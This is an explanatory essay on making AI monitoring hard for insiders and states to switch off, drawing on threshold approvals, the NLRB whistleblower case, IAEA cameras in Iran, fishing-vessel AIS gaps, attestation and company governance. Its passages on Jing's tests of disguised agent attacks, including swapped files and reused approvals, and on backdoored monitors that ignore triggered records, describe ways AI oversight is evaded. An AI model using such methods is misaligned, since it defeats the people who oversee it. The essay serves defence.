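- exactly three: 10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² = 0.81%
- exactly four: 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 = 0.045%
- all five: 0.1⁵ = 0.001%

There are 10 ways to choose three people out of five and 5 ways to choose four. The total risk is 0.86%, about a twelfth of the risk with one holder.

Holders can also be ill, asleep or on a plane, and then they block changes the company needs, such as removing a faulty collector that copies customers' passwords into the log. The table assumes each holder is also unreachable 10% of the time, again independently.

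| Rule | Enough holders give in | Too few holders are reachable |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 of 5 | 8.1% | 0.05% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.86% | 0.86% |
| 4 of 5 | 0.05% | 8.1% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.001% | 41% |

Requiring all five holders to approve would delay a legitimate change two times in five, and staff would soon look for a way around it. In practice, absences also cluster, so three of the five may well be away at once in the last week of December. Deputies help, but each one is another person who might give in to pressure.

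The company can require a different number of approvals for different changes, such as one to add a collector and three to remove one. The person who requests a change shouldn't decide which kind it is, because a "new" collector with a narrow filter could replace one that records everything.

### Holders with the same superior

The risk is 0.86% only if the holders act independently. If there is also a 5% chance that a superior they share, such as the chief executive, orders all five to approve and they obey, the risk rises to 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.0086, or about 5.8%, nearly seven times as high.

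Adding holders barely helps. A 5-of-9 rule lowers the chance that enough holders give in separately to 0.09%, but the total chance stays at about 5.1% because one order still reaches everyone.

Choosing holders who answer to different superiors helps much more. If the chief executive can order only two of the five, at least one of the other three must also give in. The chance of that is 27%, and the total risk falls to about 2.2%. If the chief executive can order only one holder, the total risk falls to about 1.1%. At a minimum, no superior should have authority over as many holders as the rule requires.

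The company might divide the authority among its head of security, a non-executive director, someone at an audit firm, a university researcher and an official at a regulator. Even these holders are not fully independent. For example, an audit firm may want the chief executive to renew its contract. The chief executive also must not be able to replace holders at will, because appointing three people who will agree to switch off the monitoring is easier than persuading reluctant holders. Replacing a holder should need the same approvals as switching off the monitoring.

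The 10% and 5% are illustrations. Martin and Mercer note that many personnel security practices are based on limited evidence, so a company will struggle to estimate how often its holders would give in. The comparison between arrangements is more reliable than any single figure. A false story about an emergency can also have the same effect as a shared superior if all five holders believe it. Each holder should therefore check a request with their own source rather than rely on the requester's summary.

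### Making the rule hold

If holders approve changes by email, an administrator can still make a change without asking them. The software that controls the settings should instead refuse any change that lacks three valid digital signatures.

Another option is to split a secret key among the holders, using a method Adi Shamir published in 1979. For a 2-of-5 rule with the secret 7, the line could be y = 7 + 2x. The first holder gets the point (1, 9), the second gets (2, 11), and so on. Any two holders can draw the line and find the secret where it crosses the vertical axis. One holder alone could draw a line from their point to any value on the axis, so they learn nothing useful. A 3-of-5 rule uses a curve that three points determine. Real systems use arithmetic that wraps around like a clock, which ensures that too few shares reveal nothing.

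When three holders combine their shares of a split key, the whole key briefly exists on one machine, whose administrator could copy it. Having each holder sign separately avoids this. With either method, someone could still rewrite the program that checks the approvals, so changes to that program need the same approvals.

### Delays, notices and emergency overrides

A waiting period gives other people time to object. The company could delay any approved reduction in monitoring by three working days. Counting only working days prevents someone from getting approval on Friday evening and having the change in place before anyone returns on Monday. Any edit to the request should restart the wait, and a single holder should be able to pause the change for another week, though not indefinitely.

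A delay is useful only if someone who might object knows about the change. The system should automatically notify outsiders, such as the witness that keeps the checkpoints, and include who asked for the change, who approved it and what it would do. An administrator might block that notice, so the system can also send the witness a signed list of current settings and pending changes every day, even if nothing has changed. A missing list then raises an alarm, as a missing heartbeat would.

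Some faults can't wait three days. If a collector is crashing the company's servers, one or two people need the power to stop it at once. An emergency override should cover one named component, alert outsiders immediately and end automatically after a few hours. Someone who took no part in it should review it within days, and if that doesn't happen, the system should block further overrides until the review is done.

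An expiry time does little if the same person can keep renewing the override. Six four-hour overrides a day amount to a permanent exemption, so every renewal should need the full threshold of approvals. The company should also ask whether an emergency requires recording to stop at all, since engineers can often stop a faulty job or close the gateway instead.

### The US National Labor Relations Board

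In 2025, a whistleblower alleged that the US National Labor Relations Board had abandoned rules of this kind on orders from above. The board investigates unfair labour practices and holds confidential information about unions and companies. The whistleblower, Daniel Berulis, worked in its IT department. His sworn declaration, part of Whistleblower Aid's *Disclosure of Cyber Security Breach and Data Exfiltration through DOGE Systems* (2025), concerned the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the Trump administration's cost-cutting team. The president had ordered agency heads to give DOGE full and prompt access to unclassified systems.

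The agency's normal procedure, as Berulis described it, was good. He had to give a reason and get approval each time he wanted administrator powers, and the most powerful role open to him lasted an hour at most. Auditors could use read-only roles.

Berulis declared that on 3 March 2025 an assistant chief information officer told him of instructions to set this procedure aside. Under those instructions, DOGE staff were to have top-level accounts with more access than the chief information officer had, and IT staff were to keep no logs or records of those accounts. The holder of such an account can hide or redirect logs and in some cases remove them. Berulis's evidence about who gave the instructions and what they covered is second-hand. NPR's *A whistleblower's disclosure details how DOGE may have taken sensitive labor data* (2025) describes a broader request, that the system not log DOGE's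 activities.

Over the following week, Berulis found a network monitor and several alerting systems switched off, and a large section of records missing. About 10 gigabytes of data appeared to have left the case management system. The assistant chief information officer for security decided to report this to a federal incident response team, but according to Berulis, instructions to drop the report came in early April.

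The agency's spokesman denied the main claims, telling NPR (2025) that the agency had not given DOGE access, that DOGE had not requested any, and that an internal investigation had found no breach. Krebs on Security (2025) found that one of the code packages in Berulis's disclosure closely resembled a program that a DOGE employee had published, which gives his account some support but doesn't show who downloaded the package. Berulis himself wrote that the missing logs and immature tools made it impossible to prove what data had left. Some of the gaps may have had innocent causes, since he described weak internal threat detection and many generic administrator accounts that nobody audited.

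The first outside inquiry to publish results did not examine the period in dispute. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, looked at two DOGE staff assigned to the agency from 16 April to 25 July 2025. GAO's *Department of Government Efficiency* (2026) reports that neither ever signed in. GAO left out March to avoid overlapping with an investigation by the agency's own inspector general. Agency officials told GAO that DOGE first contacted them on 15 April, which contradicts Berulis.

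The agency had deleted the two staff members' accounts on individual systems before GAO asked to see them, so GAO could not verify how much access those accounts had. GAO could still check the sign-in logs for the staff members' main network accounts.

The inspector general's investigation had begun by May 2025, according to FedScoop's *National Labor Relations Board watchdog investigating DOGE, potential data breach*. It was still open in July 2026, according to a Wired report in beSpacific's *Federal Investigators Say Certain DOGE Records Were Deleted* (2026). The NLRB Office of Inspector General's *Semiannual Report* (2026) contains no findings on the allegations, but it lists two relevant recommendations that the agency had not yet carried out: to review all privileged accounts every year and to meet federal requirements for logging events. The agency decided to cut the office's budget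 by $600,000 over the inspector general's objections, although the office reported no attempt to interfere with its independence.

The central allegation is therefore unproven, and the agency's own records may never settle it. If an outside body had automatically received notice of every new top-level account and every monitor that stopped running, it would have had its own evidence, which nobody inside the agency could have withdrawn. The one-hour limit on administrator access could not provide such evidence, because it worked only as long as superiors let staff follow the procedure.

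A related case at the US Treasury is better established. GAO found that the department gave a DOGE associate access to government payment systems without fully following its own security controls, according to Government Executive's *Treasury missed security controls in giving DOGE system access, GAO finds* (2026).

### Separating the duties of an AI agent

An AI agent may plan an action, decide whether it is allowed, carry it out and record it. Jing (2026), in *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents*, built a system that divides these jobs among four components. A planner drafts the action. A policy gate applies fixed rules to allow the action, refuse it or refer it to a person. If the person doesn't reply, the gate refuses the action. An executor carries out only what the gate has approved, and an auditor reviews the log later. The agent cannot write to the gate, its rules or the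 log.

Jing tested the design on 313 cases, including ordinary work, dangerous commands and attempts to disguise such commands. When the agent could act directly, 98.3% of the workable disguised attacks succeeded. A simple gate cut the success rate to 43.6%, and the full set of components cut it to 30.8%. Adding an operating-system sandbox lowered it to 7.7%, but the sandbox also blocked six of 54 harmless tasks (11.1%).

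Dividing the roles helped a great deal, but nearly a third of the attacks still got through until the sandbox limited what the agent could reach. Telling a model to ask for approval did far worse. Jing gave that instruction to Claude Opus 5, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GPT-6 Astra, which together let through 94.7% of the disguised attacks. Jing tested the models on fewer cases, so the comparison is rough, but the difference is very large.

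Two of the flaws that Jing found also matter when the approvers are human. In an early version, the gate approved a description of an action, so an agent could obtain approval, swap the file and run something else. Two of seven such swaps deleted a decoy file. Jing then tied each approval to the exact contents of the file, and none of the seven ran. In a wider set of tampering tests, this check raised the share blocked from 61% to 90%. Agents could also reuse old approvals until Jing made each one valid only once. Without the same two protections, an administrator could reuse last year's approval to pause logging for maintenance.

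The log also silently lost 31% of the records when eight processes wrote to it at once. Making the processes take turns stopped the losses but made each write about 4.5 times slower.

Jing tested his own design on one Windows computer, and the 7.7% comes from a simulation of the sandbox. When he ran attacks against the real sandbox, five of 66 took effect. That rate is similar, but the simulation had predicted that different attacks would succeed. The study also left out agents that work together, which is a serious omission because agents can approve one another's requests. If a company appoints five AI approvers built on the same model, they are closer to one holder with five votes than to five independent holders.

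### When monitoring is itself a danger

A monitoring system that nobody could stop would be dangerous. The company's logs contain employees' questions about their health, their pay and their disputes with managers. A chief executive could search them to find out who had contacted a regulator, and an administrator could look up a former partner. In 2013, the inspector general of the US National Security Agency disclosed 12 confirmed cases since 2003 in which people had deliberately misused the agency's surveillance systems, several of them to spy on partners.

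Threshold approval addresses part of the objection because any three of the five holders can stop the recording, as long as they do it openly. The company should also separate the power to stop recording from the power to read the records. The gateway can encrypt each record with a key that the log's administrators do not have. To read any records, an investigator would need a second group to approve a request that names the accounts and dates and gives a reason. The system would log each time records were read, so outsiders could see how often it happened.

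The two groups should not overlap, because someone who can read the holders' conversations may find material to pressure them with. In that case, an estimate of 10% for the chance that each holder gives in would be far too low.

Automated analysis makes this harder because the program that looks for misuse has to read everything, which gives whoever writes its search rules much of the power to read. The same program that protects the public by flagging attempts to make a weapon could help managers find organisers by flagging the word "union". New search rules should therefore go through the same approvals, delay and notice as a reduction in monitoring.

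The company also needs a written list of approved purposes, such as investigating misuse of the model, security incidents and agents that act without permission. The list should exclude performance reviews and hunting for whistleblowers. Leaders can easily describe a hunt for whistleblowers as a security investigation, so someone outside the company should decide whether to allow any search for the source of a leak.

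End dates limit how long a bad arrangement can last. Besides deleting old records on schedule, the company can make the authority to monitor expire after two years unless the board renews it. Before deciding, the board should see how often people read the records, why, and what they found. But leaders who dislike monitoring could switch it off by letting the authority lapse. To remove that temptation, the company should set the gateway to stop serving its most powerful models on the day the authority expires.

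## Monitoring on premises the monitored party controls

An expiry date in the gateway's software works only while the company does not alter that software. An outside body that monitors a whole company or country on the monitored party's premises can only make sure that it notices a shutdown and that the monitored party loses a lot by switching the monitoring off.

Nuclear inspectors have worked under these conditions for decades. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries do not divert uranium or plutonium from civilian use to weapons. The country owns the plant and controls everyone who works there, while the inspectors are mostly there only for visits.

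### Cameras, seals and continuity of knowledge

Suppose an inspector weighs and samples every container of uranium in a storeroom. Six months later, the inspector's agency needs to know whether those measurements are still valid.

Before leaving, the inspector runs a wire through each lid and secures the wire with a seal. One long-used type is a metal cap with unique scratches on the inside, which the agency photographs beforehand. Anyone with wire cutters can open the container, but making a new seal with the same scratches is very hard. Electronic seals send light through a loop of optical fibre and record when anyone opens the loop.

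The cameras that monitor the room have backup batteries, so a power cut doesn't stop them at once, and housings that show marks if someone opens them. Each camera also signs its pictures with a secret key. Without these signatures, the plant's staff could replace today's pictures with old ones of an empty room.

These methods overlap. An intact seal still shows that a container stayed shut if a camera breaks, and when a seal breaks, the pictures may show that a forklift hit it. Inspectors also compare the plant's accounts with their own measurements, and instruments on the pipes record what flows through them.

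The agency uses the term "continuity of knowledge" for an unbroken record that lets it keep relying on an old measurement. If the record breaks, inspectors can measure the containers again, though this is slow. New measurements cannot make up for a break in the record at a workshop that makes machine parts, because someone may have made parts during the gap and taken them away.

The same difference matters for AI. After a gap in monitoring, an inspector can recount a data centre's chips but cannot measure the computing they did during the gap. Someone could also have copied a newly trained model and taken it elsewhere.

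### Iran's cameras

In a 2015 deal with six world powers, Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme and extra monitoring. It stopped applying the extra measures in February 2021. The IAEA's *Iran Turns off Twenty-Seven Cameras* (2022) describes the compromise that followed. The monitoring cameras kept running, and inspectors serviced them every three months. The agency stopped analysing the recordings, which stayed under seal in Iran for it to use if Iran returned to the deal.

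Keeping the only recordings in Iran was risky. In June 2021, an incident at a workshop in Karaj damaged some of the monitoring equipment, and data was lost. The workshop made parts for centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. Iran allowed replacement cameras in December, but the agency could not be certain that the workshop had made no parts in the meantime. If the cameras had sent encrypted copies abroad as they recorded, the earlier data would have survived.

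On 8 June 2022, the agency's board censured Iran for failing to explain nuclear material at three undeclared sites, according to Gambrell (2022), in *Iran Pulls U.N. Nuke Cameras in Possible "Fatal Blow" to Deal*. In a letter dated the same day, Iran said it would remove the extra equipment and asked for inspectors to be present. The removal covered 27 cameras, an enrichment monitor and a flow meter at a heavy water plant. About 40 other cameras stayed because Iran had accepted them under a separate, more basic agreement, according to World Nuclear News' *Iran to remove monitoring cameras*.

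Iran did all this openly, so the IAEA did not need seals or signatures to detect it, but the agency still lost information. It warned that, even if Iran returned to the deal, it could no longer be fully confident that Iran had declared all the centrifuges, uranium ore concentrate and heavy water it had made since February 2021. The removal therefore reduced the value of 16 months of earlier recordings.

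The agency thought it might still be able to check Iran's declarations for consistency if the cameras were back within three to four weeks. Its head, Rafael Grossi, warned that Iran could make new centrifuges and move them to unknown places, according to The Iran Primer's *JCPOA Faces "Fatal Blow"*. Four years later, the agency still could not estimate how many centrifuges Iran had. IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) attributes this to the agency's lack of access to the workshops since February 2021.

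### Access in late 2026

Israel and the United States bombed several of Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025. The agency withdrew its inspectors for their safety, and in July Iran suspended cooperation by law. Iran and the agency agreed in September on how inspections could resume, but Iran ended the agreement in November.

The agency's last estimate of Iran's stockpile, for 13 June 2025, includes 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to as much as 60%. Weapons need roughly 90%. If enriched further, the 440.9 kg would be enough for ten nuclear weapons by one of the agency's yardsticks, according to The Straits Times' *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*. The agency no longer knows how much is left or where all of it is.

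Satellite pictures are a weak substitute for inspectors. In February 2026, they showed regular vehicle traffic around the entrance to tunnels at Isfahan where Iran had stored some of this uranium, but could not show what the vehicles carried. The agency asked to inspect the tunnels, and Iran replied that the site had been the target of illegal military attacks.

The United States and Israel began attacking Iran again on 28 February 2026. Inspectors have since visited only the Bushehr nuclear power plant, in June and September. Arab News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections* reports that in November the agency suggested gradual steps towards inspectors' return. Days later, according to Murphy's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (2026), the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling". The Times of Israel's *Iran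 says UN watchdog cannot demand inspections without condemning strikes* (2026) reports that on 29 November Iran's nuclear chief said the agency could not demand inspections while refusing to condemn the strikes.

Iran's argument is somewhat convincing for the bombed sites, since details of what survived could help an enemy choose its next targets. It is less convincing for the ten other declared facilities that the June 2025 attacks did not touch, where inspectors also had no access in the spring of 2026. Iran reported attacks on the Bushehr site in March and April 2026 but let inspectors work there at the start of June, so danger alone probably doesn't explain the refusals.

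That still does not show that Iran has diverted uranium. The agency has said only that it cannot conclude that there was no diversion.

### Fishing vessels that go silent

Research on fishing vessels can help judge why a monitoring signal has stopped. Many vessels broadcast their identity and position through the automatic identification system (AIS), which began as a way to avoid collisions. The crew can switch the transmitter off, but a signal can also disappear when no satellite is overhead or when signals interfere with each other in crowded waters.

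Welch, Clavelle and colleagues (2022), in *Hot spots of unseen fishing vessels*, looked for deliberate gaps in 3.7 billion messages from 2017 to 2019. To exclude the gaps that were hardest to interpret, they first kept only gaps of at least 12 hours, more than 50 nautical miles from shore, in areas where satellites usually picked up more than ten positions per vessel a day.

They then checked how well satellites had been receiving each vessel's signal just before it stopped. The final rule required at least 14 positions in the previous 12 hours. If a signal had come through more than once an hour and then disappeared for half a day, the crew had probably switched it off.

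This left 55,368 suspected events involving 5,269 vessels. These events hid more than 4.9 million hours of fishing vessel activity, or 6% of the total in those waters. Capping each event at two weeks lowers the share to 3.2%.

The researchers tested the rule on gaps with labeled causes. It flagged 3.72% of the innocent gaps, and about one in seven of the gaps it flagged was innocent. Their scores imply that it caught slightly less than half of the deliberate gaps, a tradeoff for making few false accusations.

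The same rule could do much worse elsewhere. Suppose the monitors in a data centre go silent 1,000 times a year, and ten of those silences are deliberate. An equally accurate test would flag about five of the ten and about 37 of the other 990, so only about 12% of the flagged silences would be deliberate.

Now suppose spare batteries and a second network connection reduce the innocent silences from 990 to 50. The test would flag about two of those and the same five deliberate ones, so about 70% of flagged silences would be deliberate. The test's accuracy hasn't changed, but a silence is much stronger evidence of deliberate action because equipment faults cause fewer silences.

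Even a deliberate silence can have an innocent motive. Welch and colleagues found signs that some crews were hiding from pirates and others were hiding good fishing grounds from competitors. Off Alaska, US trawlers that switched off AIS still had to report their positions through a separate government system, whose data competitors cannot receive. An AI company may similarly say it must protect trade secrets, but that is a much weaker reason for silence if the monitor reports only to inspectors.

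Other evidence, such as a vessel's location, can make a silence more suspicious. Vessels often went silent near the edge of another country's waters and in places where refrigerated cargo ships waited to collect fish. The *Oyang 77* disabled its AIS nine times just outside Argentina's waters before the coast guard caught it and charged it with fishing illegally inside them.

In another case, a crew switched off their vessel's transmitter but left one running on the fishing gear. The second signal revealed a meeting with a cargo ship that the crew had hidden. Both vessels had permission to transfer fish in that region, so the signal did not prove that the crew had done anything wrong.

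Most unseen activity may have a technical cause. *Unseen overlap between fishing vessels and top predators in the northeast Pacific* attributes only 11% to 16% of unseen vessel activity in that region to deliberate disabling. Inspectors should therefore treat a missing signal as evidence of wrongdoing only to the extent that they can rule out innocent explanations.

### How attestation works

A seal can show that nobody opened a computer, but not which software it runs. Attestation is a signed statement by a device about its software. Suppose a regulator wants to check remotely that the hypothetical AI company's gateway runs the version that logs every request:

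1. When the gateway starts, a small piece of code that the company cannot change computes a hash of the next program before running it. That program does the same for the one after it, and so on. A security chip combines the hashes in order, so any change to the software gives a different final value.
2. The regulator sends a new random number. This is challenge and response again, and it stops the company from replaying an old answer.
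3. The security chip signs the final value and the random number with a key that should never leave the chip. A certificate from the manufacturer shows that the key belongs to a genuine chip.
4. The regulator, acting as the verifier, checks the certificate, the signature and the random number. It then compares the final value with a list of values for approved software.

An independent reviewer has to read the gateway's source code, build the program from it and calculate the expected value for the list. Otherwise, a match shows that the software has not changed, but not that it logs anything.

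This kind of attestation describes the software the machine loaded at startup, so it can miss an attack that takes over the machine later. It also does not reveal requests that bypass the gateway.

Researchers with physical access to the hardware have defeated some commercial protections of this kind. The owner of a data centre has that access every day, so inspectors should combine attestation with tamper-evident housings and site visits.

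### Verifying agreements on AI

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) examines how governments could check each other's compliance with an agreement, such as one to test powerful AI models for dangerous abilities before releasing them widely. It covers only large projects, which use thousands of advanced chips for months.

Inspectors must check that the country has described its chip uses accurately and that it has no undeclared uses.

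Attestation mainly helps to check declared uses. Chips could record traces of the work they do, and trusted software could check those traces against the country's declaration. Inspectors would not have to see the model itself, which no country would want to show a rival. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) extends the idea to government and even military data centres. These centres could stay cut off from outside networks and release only short, verifiable statements that they had complied.

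Baker and colleagues propose five other layers of checks in case the chips' own security fails. Separate devices could intercept the data passing between chips, and sensors could measure how much power the chips use. The other three layers rely on people: whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence agencies. A flaw in the chips would not stop an engineer from reporting a violation, so the layers are less likely to fail together.

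Undeclared uses are harder to find. The proposal for hardware-enabled guarantees acknowledges that its devices reveal nothing about data centres without them. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests counting chips by their unique identifiers and comparing a site's actual power use with the power its declared chips should need.

Suppose a site declares 10,000 chips, and each needs 1.2 kilowatts including cooling. The site should use 12 megawatts. If inspectors can estimate its power use only to within 3%, about 300 extra chips could go unnoticed. That may be acceptable if the agreement covers only projects that use thousands of chips, but not if a country can hide 300 chips at each of 20 sites and use them together.

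These methods are far less mature than nuclear safeguards. In July 2025, Baker and colleagues judged that developers had yet to build or stress-test many of the technologies, and that countries could probably get around the chip features and the external devices until research made substantial progress. One unsolved problem is how to confirm that a finished chip matches its published design, which matters to a country that distrusts the supplier. Some existing chips may be so insecure that they need replacing.

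Parts of this monitoring don't need new hardware. Some of the security features are already common in AI chips because they help protect against ordinary cyberattacks. Whistleblower programmes and interviews could start with little preparation, although nobody knows how well they would work against a government that can punish its staff.

Better technology would solve only part of the problem. Iran was able to have the International Atomic Energy Agency's cameras removed in 2022, so it did not need to defeat them.

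### Making refusal costly

Baker and colleagues suggest that an agreement could define a country's refusal to cooperate as a violation, and that the other parties could presume the country is hiding a more serious one. Inspectors would then not have to prove what happened while the monitors were off.

The consequences also need to be likely and prompt. The IAEA's statute requires its board to report non-compliance to the UN Security Council, but sets no effective deadline. The board found Iran non-compliant in June 2025 but put off reporting it three times before doing so in September 2026 (ABP Live, *Iran, The IAEA And The Security Council*, 2026). That finding concerned unexplained uranium traces, not the loss of access after the strikes.

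The report to the Council may achieve little because Russia and China can veto any sanctions. Ali Vaez of the International Crisis Group, a research organisation, called it "an exercise in futility", according to AFP's *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council over nuclear 'non-compliance'* (2026).

A penalty that takes effect automatically avoids this problem. Under a clause in the 2015 deal, earlier UN sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted, so a veto could not prevent their return. Britain, France and Germany used the clause in August 2025, and the sanctions returned in September, although Russia and China disputed this.

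Iran still did not reopen its key sites. A penalty that has already taken full effect gives a country little reason to change course unless it can get the penalty lifted. Several smaller penalties that increase with time and end when the inspectors return would probably work better.

The chance of paying a penalty matters as much as its size. Suppose secrecy is worth $1 billion to a company, and the penalty is $3 billion. If the company thinks it has a 20% chance of paying, its expected cost is only $600 million. If it thinks the chance is 50%, the expected cost is $1.5 billion, which is more than secrecy is worth.

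Deadlines for repairs and inspections should depend on how much harm the monitored party could do while unobserved. Suppose a forbidden training run would need all of a data centre's chips for 60 days. An agreement could allow one day to restore a failed monitor and three days to admit inspectors. It should also limit unmonitored time to perhaps ten days a year. Otherwise, the operator could complete the run during 60 separate one-day gaps.

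A presumption against a party whose monitoring stops can be unfair if a fire, a flood or an attack caused the gap. That party should get more time but also have to offer other evidence, such as sealed recordings, a recount of its chips or access to an undamaged site. If it refuses every alternative, innocent explanations become less likely.

Iran's safeguards agreement, for example, required a report "without delay" on the affected facilities and their nuclear material. Writing that report would not have endangered inspectors, although Iran might have feared that it would reveal targets. By June 2026, the agency had still not received information on the status of those facilities.

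Chips that an outside body could switch off remotely would allow much faster penalties for breaking an agreement, but would also give that body great power over other countries' computing. Baker and colleagues advise caution and suggest requiring several parties to approve the use of such mechanisms. Without that safeguard, countries may reasonably refuse to install them.

A national regulator can act more easily against a company because it doesn't need a rival government's consent. It could make the company's licence to run its strongest models expire each week unless the outside monitor's reports keep arriving. The company could still unplug the monitor and keep running the models, but it would be breaking the law every day after the licence expired, and the regulator would not have to prove what the company was using the models for.

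## Company chains of command

A licence that expires each week puts pressure on a company only if someone outside finds out that the monitor has stopped, and the company's own leaders have the most power to hide this. A good test of any protection is therefore whether the chief executive and two willing engineers could stop the logging of the chief executive's own AI use without anyone outside the company finding out within a day.

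Suppose one engineer at an AI company runs the gateway and another runs the log store. The company has strict permissions, a policy of logging everyone and an annual internal audit. If the first engineer exempts the chief executive's account from logging and the second silences the resulting alert, they can still switch off monitoring of the chief executive without anyone else knowing.

A day is a strict limit, but the chief executive might need only a week.

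### Forethought's case for guarding against leaders

Forethought, a research organisation, argues that AI companies need controls that work against their own leaders. Its 2025 report is about coups in which one person or a small group uses AI to take over a country. Within AI companies, it considers senior executives the greatest threat. They may be allowed to use versions of a model without safeguards, or be able to demand access. They could also have a model trained to serve them covertly, which Forethought calls a secret loyalty.

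Forethought expects fewer people to have access to the strongest models over time. As models become more dangerous, companies will probably restrict what ordinary staff can use. A chief executive could demand unmonitored access as an exception, arguing that it saves time or reduces legal liability, and employees would find it hard to refuse. If AI systems then take over the research, the researchers will no longer need access either, and perhaps only the leaders will keep it.

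Forethought suggests that a company could offer models without safeguards only through an interface that logs and monitors their use, or only with several people's consent (threshold approval). Reviewers should look for patterns across many sessions and know each user's role, because a single request for help with lobbying or finding security flaws may look harmless. Different human teams should control different stages of AI development, even once AI could do all of it. A specialist team should also test the controls by trying to get an unrestricted model under realistic conditions.

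With these measures, two engineers might no longer be enough, but everyone involved would still work for the chief executive. Forethought also recommends independent boards, whistleblower protection, and telling trusted outsiders who uses the company's AI, for what, and with how much computing power. Telling outsiders could change the answer to the test. If an outside body received daily figures on each leader's computing use from a source the two engineers did not control, it could compare them with the log and notice a gap the next day.

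The chief executive could also leave the logging on and tamper with the AI model that reads the logs. In *AI Integrity*, Banerjee and Aarne (2026) discuss backdoors, which make a model misbehave when its input contains a particular trigger. They cite research in which 250 malicious documents were enough to plant a backdoor in models of up to 13 billion parameters. A monitor with a backdoor could ignore any record that contained the trigger. Banerjee and Aarne judge that models are not yet capable of sophisticated secret loyalties, in which a model schemes for someone without needing a trigger. They recommend tamper-proof logging and programmes to detect insider threats, but consider all the defences underdeveloped. A second monitor from another developer would help, because the chief executive would have to corrupt both.

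### Objections to Forethought's argument

Forethought's argument assumes AI that outperforms top experts in areas such as weapons design, strategy and hacking. In 2025, Forethought acknowledged that AI was far from this level and that people disagreed about when, or whether, it would get there. A sceptic could fairly ask why a company should pay for controls against a coup that may never be possible. Forethought replies that the capabilities could arrive quickly, while good rules take time to develop.

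A log of the leaders' use would be worth having even if nobody ever attempted a coup, because a chief executive could also misuse a strong model to search employees' private messages or break into a competitor's systems.

Rival companies might keep an ambitious leader in check. Forethought thinks several similar companies would be less dangerous than a single dominant project, but that a serious risk would remain. Rivals are also little help with logging, because they cannot see each other's logs.

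A leader strong enough to attempt a coup could perhaps remove the safeguards first. Forethought concedes that this is a real risk, but argues that one person cannot remove every safeguard. For example, a government cannot rewrite its contract with an AI company on its own, and other powerful people would resist losing their share of control. Safeguards that barely slow research are also harder to argue against. Finally, many leaders may seize power only if an easy opportunity arises.

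The point about opportunity is the most convincing one for logging, because a log that nobody can secretly switch off leaves no easy opportunity. The replies are weaker against a patient leader who spends years replacing people who might object.

Forethought accepts that controls can reduce productivity and create legal risk. For example, a court might order the company to hand over its logs. This risk may be a good reason to delete everyone's logs on a schedule, but it does not justify exempting only the leadership.

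### Reporting to the board

A security team that reports to the chief executive is in a weak position to refuse the chief executive's orders. Companies usually address this by having the head of security or internal audit report to the board, which then sets that person's pay and decides whether to dismiss them.

This can work even when a senior executive wants to stop an inquiry. In 2002, internal auditors at WorldCom, a US telecommunications company, found that the company had recorded billions of dollars of ordinary costs as investments. The chief financial officer asked the head of internal audit, Cynthia Cooper, to postpone the review. She went to the chair of the board's audit committee instead. About two weeks later, WorldCom dismissed the chief financial officer and announced that it had overstated its earnings by $3.8 billion. But the fraud had gone on for more than a year before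 the auditors found it.

Reporting to the board protects auditors who have found a problem but does not help them find one. To find problems, the internal audit team needs its own access to the list of exemptions and an independent count of requests. Even then, the board might keep the team's findings private, so the company could still fail the test.

When OpenAI's board created its Safety and Security Committee in May 2024, Altman, the chief executive, was a member. He left the committee in September 2024, and it became an independent body chaired by Zico Kolter, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University. It can delay or stop the release of a model until OpenAI deals with the committee's safety concerns.

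That power matters for the public, but it does little about a chief executive who privately uses an unreleased model. The committee also depends on staff to tell it what happens inside the company. To detect a secret exemption quickly, it would need an automatic notice whenever someone reduced the logging of a leader's account.

A board may also be unable to enforce a decision it has the legal power to make if employees and investors oppose it. In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. Investors took his side, and nearly all of the staff threatened to leave. He returned within days, and most of the directors who had dismissed him left the board. A law firm's review later concluded that the dismissal resulted from a breakdown in trust rather than concerns about product safety, and that his conduct had not required his removal.

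### Evaluators inside Anthropic

An outside auditor does not depend on the chief executive for promotion, but usually sees much less than an employee does. Until recently, outside evaluators often tested only the finished model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such testing misses risks from the company's own use of a model. These tests also reveal little about the company's procedures, including whether its monitors cover every place where the model runs.

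In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to bring independent evaluators into the company, and Altman promised the same for OpenAI. A month later, six METR employees had Anthropic hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR can dispute publicly without revealing the redacted material.

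Other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in the lowest of Anthropic's three tiers, where evaluators do narrower work and need approval to publish.

In November, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a study of how much AI was speeding up research at the company. The study discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could still share its main conclusions about risk and list which important evidence it could and could not discuss. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could help others speed up too. He also described the study as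 separate from the embedded evaluators.

The right to disclose a redaction lets readers know that something is missing and whether it mattered, even though they cannot see what it was. METR also reached conclusions that Anthropic may not have welcomed, which is some evidence of its independence. It found that the company's public risk report understated the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the models in question were low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

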